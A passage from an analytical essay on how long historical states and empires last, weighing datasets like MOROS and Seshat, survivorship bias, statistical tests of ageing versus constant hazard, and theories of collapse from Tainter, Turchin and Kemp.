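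The start and end dates mark what most experts regard as a major change in a state's form, function or sovereignty. Kemp set no threshold, such as the loss of half the territory, and calls the result a qualitative overview of expert opinion. Where the experts disagreed, MOROS lists the earliest and latest credible dates. The Byzantine Empire, for example, might have ended with its losses to the Islamic caliphate in the seventh century, the crusaders' sack of Constantinople in 1204, or the Ottoman conquest of the city in 1453. Scheffer and colleagues used both the upper and lower estimates.

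An ending in MOROS can be anything from a palace coup to the loss of government, towns and writing. A change in political form can count, such as Rome's change from republic to empire, and the end of a Chinese dynasty counts even when a rebel general simply took the throne. Kemp marked these changes of dynasty, so other researchers can remove them, but conquests and changes of constitution would still be mixed with real collapses. Kemp lists separating these as work for a later version. Until someone does this, a termination rate from MOROS is an upper limit on the rate at which its states collapsed, which may be much lower.

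Kemp excluded 30 polities whose statehood was doubtful or whose dates were too uncertain, so some famous collapses, including those of the Maya and Rapa Nui, are missing. Venice and Pisa are absent because they were city-states, and the Srivijaya Empire because its power rested on trade routes rather than land. The rule about charisma excludes realms that fall apart when their conqueror dies. These are usually short-lived, so leaving them out may change the shape of the curve by making the first decades of a state's life look safer.

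Other lists follow different rules, and the same society can have a very different lifespan in each. Elam lasts 1,000 years in Arbesman's list and about 2,000 in Ciliberti's, and Kemp left it out. Arbesman's list dates each empire from its "adulthood" instead of its foundation, so Rome starts at about the year 0 and lasts 400 years, and Byzantium follows as a separate empire of 350 years. Ciliberti's database counts the two as one entity that lasted more than a millennium, but it counts every Chinese dynasty as a new empire. Arbesman's list also has a Chinese empire called Ch'in (Qin in modern spelling) that reached adulthood around 90 BC and lasted 290 years, but those dates belong to the Han dynasty. The Qin dynasty lasted about fifteen years.

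Seshat divides Rome even more finely. According to *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution* (2022), it records the Republic alone as three polities (early, middle and late), even though culture and much of the government continued from one to the next. The Republic lasted nearly five centuries, so an even division would give three lifespans of about 160 years. Historians who divide long periods this way rarely create phases as short as ten years or as long as five hundred. This habit could produce a shortage of very short lifespans and a cluster at one or two centuries, much like the pattern that Scheffer and colleagues attribute to ageing.

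Such divisions make sense given Seshat's original purpose. Researchers mostly use it to follow a fixed region through time. *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* (2026), for example, treats successive polities in one region as a single series with a data point every hundred years. Whether the Republic is one polity or three matters little for that work but a great deal for a study of lifespans, so somebody should repeat the lifespan analysis with the continuous polities joined.

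The result may also change if one counts governments within a state. *Cliophysics*, a study of political instability in Africa, found a U-shaped failure rate in many countries: the risk of regime change was high at first, fell as the new regime settled in, and rose again later. Young regimes in modern states are therefore often at risk, even if young states in the ancient world were safe.

### Why the tests do not settle the matter

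Ciliberti's main evidence for a constant hazard is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test finds the largest gap, at any age, between the share of empires that lasted at least that long and the share that the exponential curve predicts. The p-value is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least that large if the curve were right. Ciliberti obtained a p-value of 0.71, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and called this strong evidence for the exponential curve, while acknowledging in a footnote that a high p-value does not prove it.

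The test assumes that the researcher chose the curve before looking at the data. Ciliberti instead set the curve's mean to 298 years to match the mean of the 168 lifespans. A curve fitted to the data lies closer to them than one chosen in advance, so the p-value comes out too high. Statisticians have a version of the test with stricter limits for this situation.

The correction would probably not change the result. With 168 cases, a p-value of 0.71 corresponds to a largest gap of about 5 percentage points between the data and the exponential curve. The ordinary test rejects the exponential when the gap exceeds about 10 points, and the stricter version does so at about 8. A more serious weakness is that many other curves would also pass, including some in which a state's risk of ending rises with age.

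Suppose a state's risk of ending starts at 0.2% a year, rises steadily to 0.4% over its first two centuries, and then stays there. This is the kind of ageing that Scheffer and colleagues describe. The average lifespan would be 293 years, almost the same as Ciliberti's average, and the survival curve would never be more than 7 percentage points from the curve for a constant risk with the same average lifespan. A sample of 168 could easily miss a difference that small, so Ciliberti's result does not contradict moderate ageing.

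Scheffer and colleagues had more cases and a better method for testing whether states become more likely to end as they age, because they directly compared a model in which the risk rises with age to one in which it stays constant. But the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which they used for the comparison, can only rank the models it is given, and the comparison assumes that the list of states is a fair sample. Wand shows that a constant risk would produce nearly the same curve as ageing if short-lived states were less likely to enter the record.

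Smaller studies add little. Kemp mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties whose lifespans followed a power law, a distribution with more very long lives than an exponential. In *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences*, Harper analysed 87 civilisations from a list that Kemp published in 2019 and concluded that a civilisation's risk of ending is low for most of its life, then climbs steeply in old age. Harper puts the median lifespan at about 840 years, which cannot be right because the median in Harper's own ranking of the same lifespans is only about 240.

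The curve that Harper fitted to that ranking implies an average lifespan of 336 years. *Contact Inequality* (2020), a study of how old any alien civilisation we meet is likely to be, gives the same average for past human civilisations and describes their lifespans as exponentially distributed. Both probably used the same list. If so, the exponential is the more believable reading, although *Contact Inequality* warns that the sample is neither representative nor unbiased.

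### One curve for many different states

Even a perfect survival curve for thousands of states would not show how the risk to any one state changes as it ages. States differ in their neighbours, land and institutions, and the most fragile tend to end first, so those that survive to a given age are tougher on average than the original group.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 new states, half are fragile, with a 1% chance of ending each year, and half are sturdy, with a 0.2% chance. Nobody can tell the two kinds apart, and each state's yearly risk stays the same for as long as it lasts.

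| Years since founding | Fragile states left | Sturdy states left | Average hazard of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.60% a year |
| 100 | 184 | 409 | 0.45% |
| 200 | 68 | 335 | 0.33% |
| 500 | 3 | 184 | 0.21% |

None of the states grew stronger as they matured, but a historian with only the totals would see the risk fall by almost two thirds over five centuries and might conclude that they had. Demographers have the same problem with people. *Frailty or resilience?* notes that unseen differences in frailty distort the pattern of deaths by age.

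If each state faces a constant risk of ending, but some states face a higher risk than others, the average risk among surviving states can only fall with age. The rise that Scheffer and colleagues found over the first two centuries must therefore have another cause, either that states become more fragile as they age or that short-lived states are missing from the data. Differences between states might still explain why the risk levels off afterwards. Individual states could keep growing more fragile after 200 years while the weakest disappear from the sample, and the two effects could roughly cancel. A particular state would then be in more danger at 300 years than at 200, even though the average risk stayed flat.

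The same could be true of Ciliberti's empires. The average lifespan in the two-type example is 300 years, close to Ciliberti's 298, but the median is only 141 and the standard deviation is 412. Ciliberti's median of 210 and standard deviation of 310 rule out a mixture of constant hazards as extreme as this one. They do not rule out large differences between empires whose risk of collapse also rose with age, because ageing raises the median and narrows the spread. The lifespans as a group could therefore fit a memoryless curve even if every empire's risk rose as it aged.

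### Following the size of individual empires

Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by following particular empires through time. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, did so for 14 empires: four maritime ones, including the British and Spanish; six on land, including the Mongol and Mughal; and four wartime ones, such as Nazi Germany and Napoleonic France. They modelled territory with the equation

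dx/dt = r x (1 − e^(αt))

where x is the empire's area as a share of its maximum and t is the number of years from the peak, negative before it and positive after. The constant r is the natural rate of expansion. The term e^(αt) stands for the burden of administering and defending the empire, which Roman and colleagues call the chronophage, or time-eater, and α is the rate at which that burden grows.

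Long before the peak, e^(αt) is close to zero and the empire expands at almost the full rate r. At the peak it equals one and growth stops. Afterwards it exceeds one, and the empire shrinks at an increasing rate. The best fit for Britain has a peak in 1923, r = 1.3% a year and α = 7% a year. The modelled empire was growing by nearly 1.3% a year in 1873. It was shrinking by about 4% a year by 1943 and about 21% a year by 1963.

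The title could mislead, because demographers know Benjamin Gompertz for the law that human mortality rises exponentially with age, whereas this model describes an empire's area. The model does not include the probability that an empire will end, so it cannot be used to tell whether that risk rises with age or stays constant. It also contains no information about population, technology or standard of living. It is of little use for prediction, because the fitted α ranges from 0.0005 a year for the Islamic Caliphate to 8 for Imperial Japan, and each value depends on data that include the decline.

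The significance of the good fits depends on which cases were chosen. Roman and colleagues required each empire to have one coherent strategy, sustained expansion, dominance over its neighbours during its rise, and early growth that took few resources. They excluded Rome for its long plateau, Byzantium for its several cycles of loss and recovery, and the Ottomans for their reforms and powerful rivals. They present these exclusions as limits on the model, but the common path of rise, peak and decline is partly a result of leaving such cases out.

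They also smoothed out some sudden losses, arguing that these probably came from the way Taagepera recorded areas. The Mongol Empire's recorded drop from 24 million to 11 million square kilometres in a single year may well be such an artefact. But the Portuguese Empire's loss of 90% of its area between 1820 and 1822 was real, since Brazil declared independence in 1822, and smoothing it makes a sudden political break look like gradual exhaustion.

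The evidence for the burden itself is only suggestive. Britain's Colonial Service grew from about 1,000 overseas officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954, or 5 to 7% a year, which is close to the fitted α. But Roman and colleagues measured the burden by state spending for Qing China and by the square root of GDP for Nazi Germany. If the measure can be chosen separately for each empire, it is fairly easy to find one that grows at about the right rate, and a matching rate would not prove that the burden caused the decline.

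Ciliberti roughly measured each empire's extent by counting the modern countries it covered. By this measure, empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to about one and a half times their starting size and stayed there until they ended. Only the longer-lived ones shrank noticeably, over roughly the last fifth of their lives. Ciliberti infers that large empires more often fell to rare outside shocks, such as invasions or major changes in climate, than to slow internal decay. The measure is crude, but if it is even roughly right, no one could have predicted the end of many empires from changes in their territory.

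### The chance of lasting a thousand years

If empires are memoryless with a mean lifespan of 298 years, the chance that a new one lasts at least a thousand years is

S(1000) = exp(−1000/298) = 0.035

or 3.5%. That would be about six of Ciliberti's 168 empires. Four or five did last that long, depending on whether one counts Rome and Byzantium together, so the formula describes the sample reasonably well.

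The 3.5% is the share of new empires expected to last a thousand years, in the sense that historians would still regard them as the same empire, as they do the Republic of Venice. It is not an estimate of how likely a technology or a global civilisation is to survive that long.

The figure also varies with the sample and the shape of the curve. Arbesman's mean of 220 years would reduce it to 1.1%. In the example where the hazard doubles over two centuries, the mean is 293 years and the chance is 2.2%. In the mixture of fragile and sturdy states, the mean is 300 years and the chance is 6.8%, because many more of the sturdy states last a very long time. The gap is wider for an empire that has already lasted 500 years, which has a 19% chance of lasting another 500 if lifespans are memoryless and a 36% chance in the mixture.

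## Which societies are missing from the record

The survival curves in these studies describe only the states that researchers listed. To be listed, a state had to leave evidence, somebody had to study it, and a researcher had to accept it as a state with usable dates. States that lasted only a few years are less likely to meet each of these conditions, so the lists are prone to survivorship bias, the error caused by leaving out short-lived or vanished cases. This makes endings look rarer than they were, while other gaps in the record make them look more common.

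### How short-lived states drop out

Wand describes several ways a state that collapsed soon after it formed can be missing from the record. It may have left too few objects for archaeologists to find. Historians may have classed it as a revolt or an interlude, as they might class the English Commonwealth, the eleven-year republic that followed the execution of Charles I. Because Seshat's researchers mostly sampled the past at hundred-year intervals, a state that began and ended between two sampling points would be absent unless someone added it deliberately.

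Sampling once a century misses many short-lived states, because it includes only those that exist at the turn of a century. If states begin at random dates, one that lasts 15 years has a 15% chance of being included, one that lasts 60 years has a 60% chance, and one that lasts 100 years is certain to be. The Qin, who ruled China from 221 to 206 BC, would be missed. But the sampling interval cannot explain everything that Scheffer and colleagues found. In their data, the risk of ending kept rising for another century after states reached age 100, and sampling once a century misses no states that old.

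Seshat's choice of places also favours large states. According to *Rise of the war machines*, Seshat samples fixed areas of roughly 100 by 100 km, such as a river basin or a mountain valley. A large empire probably covers at least one of these areas, while a small kingdom can easily lie outside them all. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of quantitative research on history, reports that Seshat began with thirty areas and has since expanded. It also reports that Seshat's polities tend to be larger and more complex than those in comparable databases.

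A bias towards large states may distort the record of how states ended more than the record of how long they lasted. James Bennett's *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (2022) simulates the Old World. In the simulation, 30% of states collapse from internal pressures and growing neighbours annex the rest. All of the largest empires collapse internally, but they do not last correspondingly longer. If real states behaved the same way, a list biased towards large ones would make internal collapse look more common than it was.

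Statisticians who study companies have a similar problem with firms that closed before anyone began to observe them. *Left-truncated discrete lifespans* (2024) warns that ignoring these cases introduces "immortal time bias". A company that had to survive five years to enter a register cannot appear there as a failure at age two, so the early years look free of risk. Statisticians usually correct for this by counting each company's risk only from the age at which it entered the register. Historians could do the same for states if they noted when each one first met the criteria for inclusion. The correction matters for MOROS because a new state could take years to meet its criteria.

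### Unwritten societies and famous collapses

The Hohokam, who dug long irrigation canals in what is now southern Arizona, left no writing. In the Hohokam entry in Seshat's *crisis consequences*, researchers recorded that the society fragmented and inferred that it declined and collapsed. They coded epidemics, uprisings, civil war, conquest and assassination as "suspected unknown", and how the society ended is still largely unknown.

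The gaps in the record differ from place to place, even where archaeologists have dug extensively. *Housing inequality and settlement persistence are associated across the archaeological record* reports that larger sites are probably under-represented in samples from Europe, Japan and the US Southwest, but may be over-represented in those from Mesoamerica, so no single correction for lost evidence would suit the whole world.

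Scholars also choose which societies to study. *Navigating polycrisis* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) criticises research on past environmental crises for usually concentrating on a few well-known collapses. Its counterexamples include the Mughal Empire, Ptolemaic Egypt and Japan's Ashikaga shogunate, which all survived major droughts. The Ottoman Empire survived a worse crisis in the 1590s, when the eastern Mediterranean's longest drought in six centuries coincided with rebellions, foreign wars and disease. Parts of the empire lost at least half their people between the 1580s and the 1630s, but the state lasted until the twentieth century.

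Concentrating on famous cases makes collapse look more common than it was. Suppose ten states suffer a severe drought and two of them collapse. If historians write about both collapses but only one of the eight survivors, readers will see collapse in two out of three cases, when the true rate was one in five.

### Wand's model

To estimate how much of the apparent ageing of states could come from short-lived states missing from the record, Wand first assumed that states do not age, meaning that they end at a constant rate a. The number of states that last t years is then proportional to exp(−at), so short lifespans are always more common than long ones.

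Wand then assumed that the chance of a state entering the data depends on how long it lasted, and set this chance at 1 − exp(−bt). It is close to zero for a state that lasted a few months and approaches one for a state that lasted many centuries. A larger b means that researchers need less time to notice a state. Multiplying the two expressions gives the pattern of recorded lifespans:

exp(−at) × (1 − exp(−bt)) = exp(−at) − exp(−(a+b)t)

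At t = 0 the two terms on the right are equal, so the curve starts at zero. It rises because the second term shrinks faster, then falls as the first term shrinks too. The peak is at t = ln(1 + b/a)/b. If a is 1/200 (states last 200 years on average) and b is 1/100, the peak is at 100 × ln 3, or about 110 years. A historian would see few early endings and a cluster about a century after founding, although every state had the same risk of ending throughout its life.

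With the same values, 1,000 states would appear in the record as follows:

| Age at which the state ended | States that existed | States in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 years | 221 | 45 |
| 50–100 | 172 | 89 |
| 100–200 | 239 | 181 |
| 200–400 | 233 | 217 |
| Over 400 | 135 | 135 |
| Total | 1,000 | 667 |

A third of the states are missing, and more than three quarters of those ended before they were 100. The recorded states lasted 267 years on average, compared with 200 for all states, so a researcher would estimate a hazard of about 0.37% a year when the true figure is 0.5%. Among recorded states, the hazard also appears to rise with age, from 0.25% a year at age 50 to 0.36% at 100, 0.45% at 200 and 0.48% at 300, and it never exceeds 0.5%. This is very close to the pattern that Scheffer and colleagues attribute to ageing, in which risk rises for two centuries and then levels off.

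To compare the two explanations, Wand fitted this model to both of their datasets and used the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters the researcher can adjust, and L is the likelihood of the observed lifespans under the model with its best parameter values. A lower score is better. The two models have the same number of parameters, so their scores differ only because of fit. On MOROS, the ageing model scored lower by about 1.1, which means the data were exp(1.1/2), or about 1.7, times as likely under the ageing model as under the missing-data model. This advantage is negligible, whereas a difference of 10 would correspond to a factor of about 150. The ageing model had a larger advantage on Seshat, though Wand still considers the missing-data model reasonably accurate there.

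Wand calls the study an illustration and does not intend it to falsify the findings of Scheffer and colleagues. The formula for a state's chance of entering the data is a simple guess, and Wand suggests that a steeper one might be more realistic, since a long-lived state also had more time to appear in its neighbours' writings. Scheffer and colleagues had already acknowledged that their selection "does pose a bias against areas with less well documented states".

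Nobody has measured b independently, so we can't tell from the lifespans alone which explanation is right. In the example above, a list of 324 states would be missing about 160 others, which is a lot but not implausible for almost four thousand years of world history. If lost traces were the main cause, the shortage of early endings should be smaller in well-documented regions, but Scheffer and colleagues found similar patterns in China, Europe and the Americas. This is some evidence against lost traces but not against classification, since historians with excellent records can still decide that a brief regime was only a revolt. A better test would be to take one well-documented region, include every regime that governed territory there, however briefly, and check whether the shortage remained.

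### Polities left out of MOROS

The 30 polities that Kemp excluded from MOROS include the Maya, Minoan Crete, the Moche of Peru and the Indus civilisation, whose people left their great cities and stopped using their script after about 1900 BC. All of these lost far more complexity than a society loses in a change of dynasty, so leaving them out makes collapse look less common than it was. Rapa Nui was also excluded, but adding it would do little to correct this, because it probably had no collapse before the 1860s.

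Other exclusions make states look shorter-lived than they were. Venice and the Papal States, which each lasted more than a thousand years, are left out. However, adding both to a list of 324 states with an average lifespan of, say, 250 years would raise the average by only about five years.

The 30 excluded polities would make up only about 6% of the total if added to the 440 in MOROS, but excluding them could have a larger effect on the number of collapses, because most endings in MOROS may not have been collapses. If only 50 were, ten more from the excluded polities would increase the number by a fifth. The exclusions also narrow the range of societies. Half of the 30 come from sub-Saharan Africa, the Americas and the Pacific, where many societies left no written records and dates are harder to establish.

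### States that have not ended

*States have a shelf life of about 200 years* includes only premodern states, on the grounds that a society's lifespan can't be measured until it has ended. But a hazard rate can be estimated without knowing every lifespan. If a state still exists after 300 years, survival analysis can count the 300 years it has survived so far. If the hazard is constant, the best estimate of it is the number of endings divided by the total number of years that all the states have lasted, including those that still exist.

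Leaving out survivors can make endings look much more common than they are. Suppose five states ended after 100 years and five others still exist at 300. A researcher who drops the survivors gets an average lifespan of 100 years and a hazard of 1% a year. Treating the survivors as if they ended today, as Shermer did, gives an average of 200 years and a hazard of 0.5%. The correct hazard is five endings divided by the ten states' combined 2,000 years, or 0.25% a year.

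A cut-off date can cause the same error. If a list includes only states that had ended by 1800, a state founded in 1700 can appear on it only if it failed within a century. Scheffer and colleagues wanted to keep modern states separate. Researchers can do this without discarding the survivors if they count each state that existed in 1800 as having survived to its age on that date, and ignore what happened to it later. The Ottoman Empire, founded around 1300, would then count as surviving for about 500 years, with no end recorded. *Cliopatria*, a database of political entities from 3400 BC to AD 2024, could help identify the states that existed in 1800.

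### Endings that happened together

In MOROS, 1177 BC is a rough date for the collapse of the Bronze Age network of states, although Kemp notes that the process took decades. These states traded and fought with each other and shared some of the same troubles, but treating each one as a separate case in a statistical test means assuming that their ends were unrelated.

Counting states that fell in the same regional disaster separately makes collapse look more common, because one disaster becomes several events. It has less effect on the average risk to a state, because each of those states did end. But it makes the estimate of that risk look too precise. If 324 states had always fallen in groups of four, they would provide only as much information as 81 independent cases, and the true margin of error would be twice as wide as the calculated one.

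Conquest also links the ends of states, because one state often ends when its neighbour expands. Even distant cases may share a cause. *From Regions to the World* observes that the most severe crises have historically stayed regional, even when a global natural event caused several at once.

But treating linked states as independent makes a widespread collapse look much less likely than it is. In the earlier example of ten states, the chance of all ten ending within a century would be 39% if they always fell together, instead of one in 11,000.

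### Recording severity and survival

To correct these problems, a database would need to record how much each society lost and include societies that survived similar trouble. Seshat's Crisis Database (CrisisDB) tries to do both. In the 2023 version, Hoyer and colleagues checked about 170 crises for 13 possible outcomes, such as an assassination, an uprising, a civil war, an epidemic or a collapse, and added them up to give each crisis a severity score. This lets readers distinguish a coup from the loss of cities and government, which they couldn't do from a list of start and end dates.

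The results suggest that collapse was an unusual outcome. *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (FJehn, 2024) summarises an early version of the team's main study of the database. The median crisis lasted 22 years and about half led to some kind of civil war, but only around 5% led to collapse. If a typical state had one crisis a century, which is only a guess, the collapse hazard would be about 0.05% a year. Ciliberti's rate for the end of an empire by any means is almost seven times as high.

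The 5% is uncertain because the team started with 250 cases and dropped 82 for lack of data. Five per cent of the remaining 168 is about eight collapses. The share of all 250 would be about 3% if none of the dropped cases was a collapse, and 36% if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but societies that collapsed thoroughly may well have left the poorest records. FJehn notes that very minor crises are also less likely to enter the historical record. This bias works in the other direction and could help explain why Hoyer, Francois and colleagues (2026) found so few mild outcomes.

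The severity score gives every outcome equal weight, so the murder of a king counts for as much as an epidemic. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the main study, reports that the outcomes were uncorrelated, so two crises with the same score may have had little in common. Missing evidence also lowers the score. For the Hohokam, researchers recorded or inferred three outcomes, inferred that one was absent, and listed nine as unknown. If unknowns count as zero, the score is 3, but the true figure could be as high as 12.

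Crises that never fully developed are the hardest to record because, as an article on Resilience points out, they leave little mark on history. Hoyer's team started from a theory about the pressures that build up before unrest, including falling living standards and competition among elites, and searched for societies that had those pressures but avoided a full crisis. One example is Britain in the Chartist period of 1838 to 1857, when reforms improved workers' wages and safety. The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, says that such reforms rarely solved the problem completely or for good. The method also relies on the theory being right, because if those pressures do not usually cause a crisis, some of these societies may have had none to avert.

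Researchers can avoid this dependence by starting with a shock dated from natural evidence, such as tree rings or ice cores, and recording what happened to every society it reached. Hoyer and colleagues recommend studying all or most of the societies that shared a climate. They cite a 2020 study in which the archaeologist Peter Peregrine examined a wide selection of societies at the start of the Late Antique Little Ice Age, a cold period that began in the sixth century. He found that some suffered much less disruption than others.

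## Why complex societies become fragile, and whether the causes still operate

The cold of the sixth century disrupted some societies far more than others, so it can't alone explain what happened to them. Roman raises the same objection to most theories that attribute collapse to an outside shock. The Minoans had lived through earthquakes before, and Rome had fought off raiders for centuries, usually by becoming more complex. A theory of collapse needs to explain why a society that had coped with such shocks for so long could no longer do so.

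Past collapses are a guide to our future only if their causes still operate. Scholars have offered four main explanations for why complex societies become fragile: complexity comes to consume more resources than it yields, too many people compete for elite posts, rulers take too much from their subjects, or failures spread between closely connected parts of the society.

### Diminishing returns on complexity

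Joseph Tainter argues that societies respond to threats and shortages by adding soldiers, officials, canals or laws, all of which take food or money to maintain. People usually try the cheap and effective measures first, so later ones bring less benefit for the same cost. Eventually a new measure costs more than it returns. By then the society has little in reserve for the next emergency, and some of its members would be better off without the society.

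Suppose a kingdom uses a tenth of its harvest to support an army and officials, who prevent losses worth 30% of the harvest. A second tenth prevents a further 12%, and a third prevents 6%. The third tenth uses more than it saves, although all three together still save 48% of the harvest while using 30%. The obvious response is to cut the third tenth and keep the other two, so diminishing returns alone would shrink the state without causing it to collapse. A collapse also requires something that prevents an orderly retreat, such as officials who refuse to give up their posts or a frontier that can't be defended with a smaller army.

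Rome is Tainter's best-known case. In the interview *Fragile, impermanent things*, he describes how the Romans met the troubles of the third century AD with a larger government and a larger, more complicated army. Peasants had to support both from their harvests, and the empire had to spend more and more just to maintain itself. Stephen Davies, of the British think tank the Institute of Economic Affairs, notes in *From Regions to the World* that the same period brought serious inflation and a debased currency.

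These costs left evidence, but the benefits are much harder to trace because nobody knows what the empire would have lost with a smaller army. Without a separate measure of the benefits, a historian can always claim that a state's returns had turned negative if it fell and had not if it survived. The eastern half of the empire inherited much the same costly system and outlived the western half by almost a thousand years.

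Tainter later put more weight on energy. A society can sustain extra complexity if it finds a new supply of energy, but agrarian societies could rarely find one. Nearly all their energy came from crops, animals and wood, so a large increase usually meant taking more land. Industrial societies escaped that limit. Davies describes a series of long economic cycles, three of which drew on a new source of energy: water power from 1750, coal and steam from about 1820, and oil and electricity from 1890. Each new set of technologies arrived as the gains from the previous set were running out.

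Davies thinks nothing comparable has arrived since 1960, and expects a serious global crisis unless inventors find better ways to store energy. Three cycles are weak evidence for a forecast, and solar panels and batteries have both become about 90% cheaper since 2010. The agrarian limit on energy no longer applies, at least for now, but each new solution still tends to require more resources than the last, so Tainter's mechanism could still operate if energy supplies stopped growing.

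Tainter also argues that a society can simplify completely only if it is fairly isolated, because otherwise a strong neighbour will move in and keep much of the system running. Davies cites the Arabs, who revived complex government in the Middle East and Iran after the sixth-century crisis. The United States played a similar part in the twentieth century, after two world wars and a depression. No large society is isolated today, so a regional collapse should be less likely to be complete. But if the whole connected system failed, no outsider could restore it.

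### Too many rivals for elite posts

Structural-demographic theory, which Jack Goldstone developed and Peter Turchin extended, begins with population growth. When the population grows faster than the land can feed it, wages fall and rents rise. Landowners grow richer and have more children who expect high office, but the number of offices barely increases. Disappointed candidates form factions and recruit supporters among the poor. The government has more people to pay off and less money to do it with, which often leads to civil war. War and disease then reduce both the population and the elite, and the cycle can begin again.

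Europe in the early fourteenth century fits much of this sequence. According to Davies, farmers were ploughing ever poorer land, grain yields were falling, lords were demanding more from peasants, and nobles and clergy were competing harder among themselves. The wet, cold weather of 1315 was less extreme than the cooling that followed the eruption of 536, but it started the worst famine in more than two centuries because Europe had no spare capacity left. Even so, most European institutions changed rather than collapsed. The Black Death arrived from outside a generation later, which makes it hard to say how much of the turmoil came from population pressure.

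James Bennett's *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* is a more systematic test. It uses a computer simulation of Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BC to AD 1500, divided into regions of about 25,000 square kilometres. Each farming state has peasants and a small class of warriors, for whom it reserves 5% of what the land can support. A state annexes a neighbour's region if it can send 20% more warriors there than the defender can. A state's warriors keep multiplying after it can no longer expand. When their number in any one region reaches 85% of what that region can support, the state splits in two and the halves fight.

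This works like a clock. If p is the number of warriors as a share of the limit, and growth slows as the land fills up, then at Bennett's growth rate of 1.35% a year

dp/dt = 0.0135 × p × (1 − p)

A warrior population that starts at 28% of its limit reaches 85% in 200 years, while one that starts at 0.7% takes 500. Bennett reports nearly the same lifespans for states, about 500 years for small, independent ones that begin with few people and about 200 for those that form when others break up, because they inherit larger populations. Growth toward a limit would also make older states more likely to end, as Scheffer and colleagues found in their data.

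In Bennett's simulation, internal crisis ended 30% of states, including all the largest, which few rivals were strong enough to invade. The 30% is the output of a model that assumes crowding among warriors causes civil war, not a share observed in history.

The case for the model therefore depends on how well it matches real history. It accounts for 73% of the variation in where large states stood over the three thousand years. But an earlier model by Turchin and colleagues accounted for 65% without including population growth or elite rivalry. In that model, states rose and fell as they gained and lost traits that help large groups cooperate. Both models included geography and military pressure from steppe nomads, and these factors probably explain most of the match. Bennett's model also predicts a few giant states in Europe after AD 500, when there were in fact many small ones. The simulation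 shows that elite rivalry could have driven the rise and fall of states, but it is weak evidence that elite rivalry did so.

Roman argues that rivalry among elites and tension between classes exist in every society, so a historian can always find some just before a collapse. Turchin's supporters can reply that the theory concerns how far these pressures rise, which researchers can measure from wages, rents and the number of people with titles. This is a good answer where such records survive, but most ancient states left too few.

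The agrarian half of the theory hardly applies to industrial countries. Food production there has grown faster than population for two centuries, wages have risen, and most rich countries now have too few births to replace each generation. The rivalry among elites could continue without population pressure, because universities can produce more would-be leaders than there are positions. In 2010 Turchin forecast growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the following decade, and political unrest in the United States did increase. One successful forecast supports the theory only modestly, and unrest is much less severe than collapse.

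Conquest has also become much rarer, and few states have disappeared through annexation by a neighbour since 1945. If annexation caused 70% of past endings, as in Bennett's simulation, then removing it from Ciliberti's rate of 0.34% a year gives a minimum of 0.1%, or about a 10% chance of ending in a century. The actual risk would be higher, because states that avoid conquest last long enough to face their own internal crises, as the largest simulated empires did, and more of them would then end from other causes.

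### Inequality and extraction

Kemp (2025), in *Goliath’s Curse*, offers a more political explanation. Kemp avoids the word "civilisation" and instead calls a society a Goliath if some of its members dominate others, mainly by force, in order to control their labour and energy. Wismayer, in *Humanity’s Endgame*, a profile of Kemp, lists the three conditions that let Goliaths form:

- Resources that are easy to see, store and steal, such as grain.
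- Weapons that a few people can monopolise, such as bronze swords.
- Land that people cannot easily leave.

Kemp argues that these systems then weaken themselves. In a 2025 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, he says that settlements usually start out fairly equal, but those with power use it to gain more, and wealth and authority become concentrated in fewer hands. Ordinary people grow poorer and have less reason to defend the system, while the elite fight over what they have taken. A drought or an invasion that an earlier generation would have survived can then cause the society to collapse.

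Cahokia, a city of earth pyramids near the Mississippi, followed this sequence. By about 1100 it had 10,000 to 15,000 people and a priestly ruling class. One of its mounds held 272 bodies, many of them sacrifices. Within a few decades, people had built a wall around the centre and begun to leave. The population halved in fifty years, and just over a century later the city and a large area around it were empty. Kemp notes that Native Americans of the region have no stories about the place, as if they had deliberately forgotten it.

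The order of events at Cahokia suggests, but doesn't show, that inequality caused the collapse. If most settlements become less equal as they get older, most will end after a period of high inequality, whatever the cause. A proper test would compare unequal societies with more equal ones of the same age and size. The Fairness Foundation's *Cursed by inequality*, a summary of a talk by Kemp, makes the stronger claim that rising inequality underlies every major collapse. Even if this is true, it doesn't help to distinguish states that fell from those that survived, because all the survivors were hierarchies too.

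In Kemp's data, states lasted 326 years on average, but empires of more than a million square kilometres lasted 155. If a state's risk of ending doesn't change with age, the larger empires were about twice as likely to end in any given year (0.65% against 0.31%). Kemp takes this as a sign that the largest states are more fragile. The shorter lifespans may also reflect how these empires formed, because several of the largest, such as the Mongol Empire, grew by rapid conquest and never had a settled government across their whole territory.

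Most published criticism of the book comes from readers who share many of Kemp's concerns. Smaje (2026), in *Remember David*, admires it but thinks Kemp gives too much weight to grain. Potatoes did not help the Irish escape the state in the nineteenth century, and governments have taxed land and people for thousands of years without needing to see the harvest. Smaje thinks cereals mattered more because they fed dense populations. The review also argues that Kemp idealises hunter-gatherers and objects to his treatment of kings as mere bandits.

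The complaint about kings matters most for Kemp's theory of collapse. If people see their rulers as legitimate, or get something in return, a state can take a great deal from them and still keep their loyalty. How much rulers take would then be a poor guide to how fragile the state is.

Other critics criticise the book's lessons for today. In *‘Goliath's Curse’* (2026), a review on Resilience, the writer Ted Trainer calls the book important but says it fails to identify the path that humanity should now take. This criticism does not dispute the book's account of history. A columnist for Scoop, a New Zealand news site, objects to drawing any lessons about humanity's future from the past, and accuses Kemp of leaving assumptions about human nature unexamined. The objection to drawing any such lessons is too broad, since the columnist accepts one of them, Kemp's contrast between regional collapses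 in the past and a global one today.

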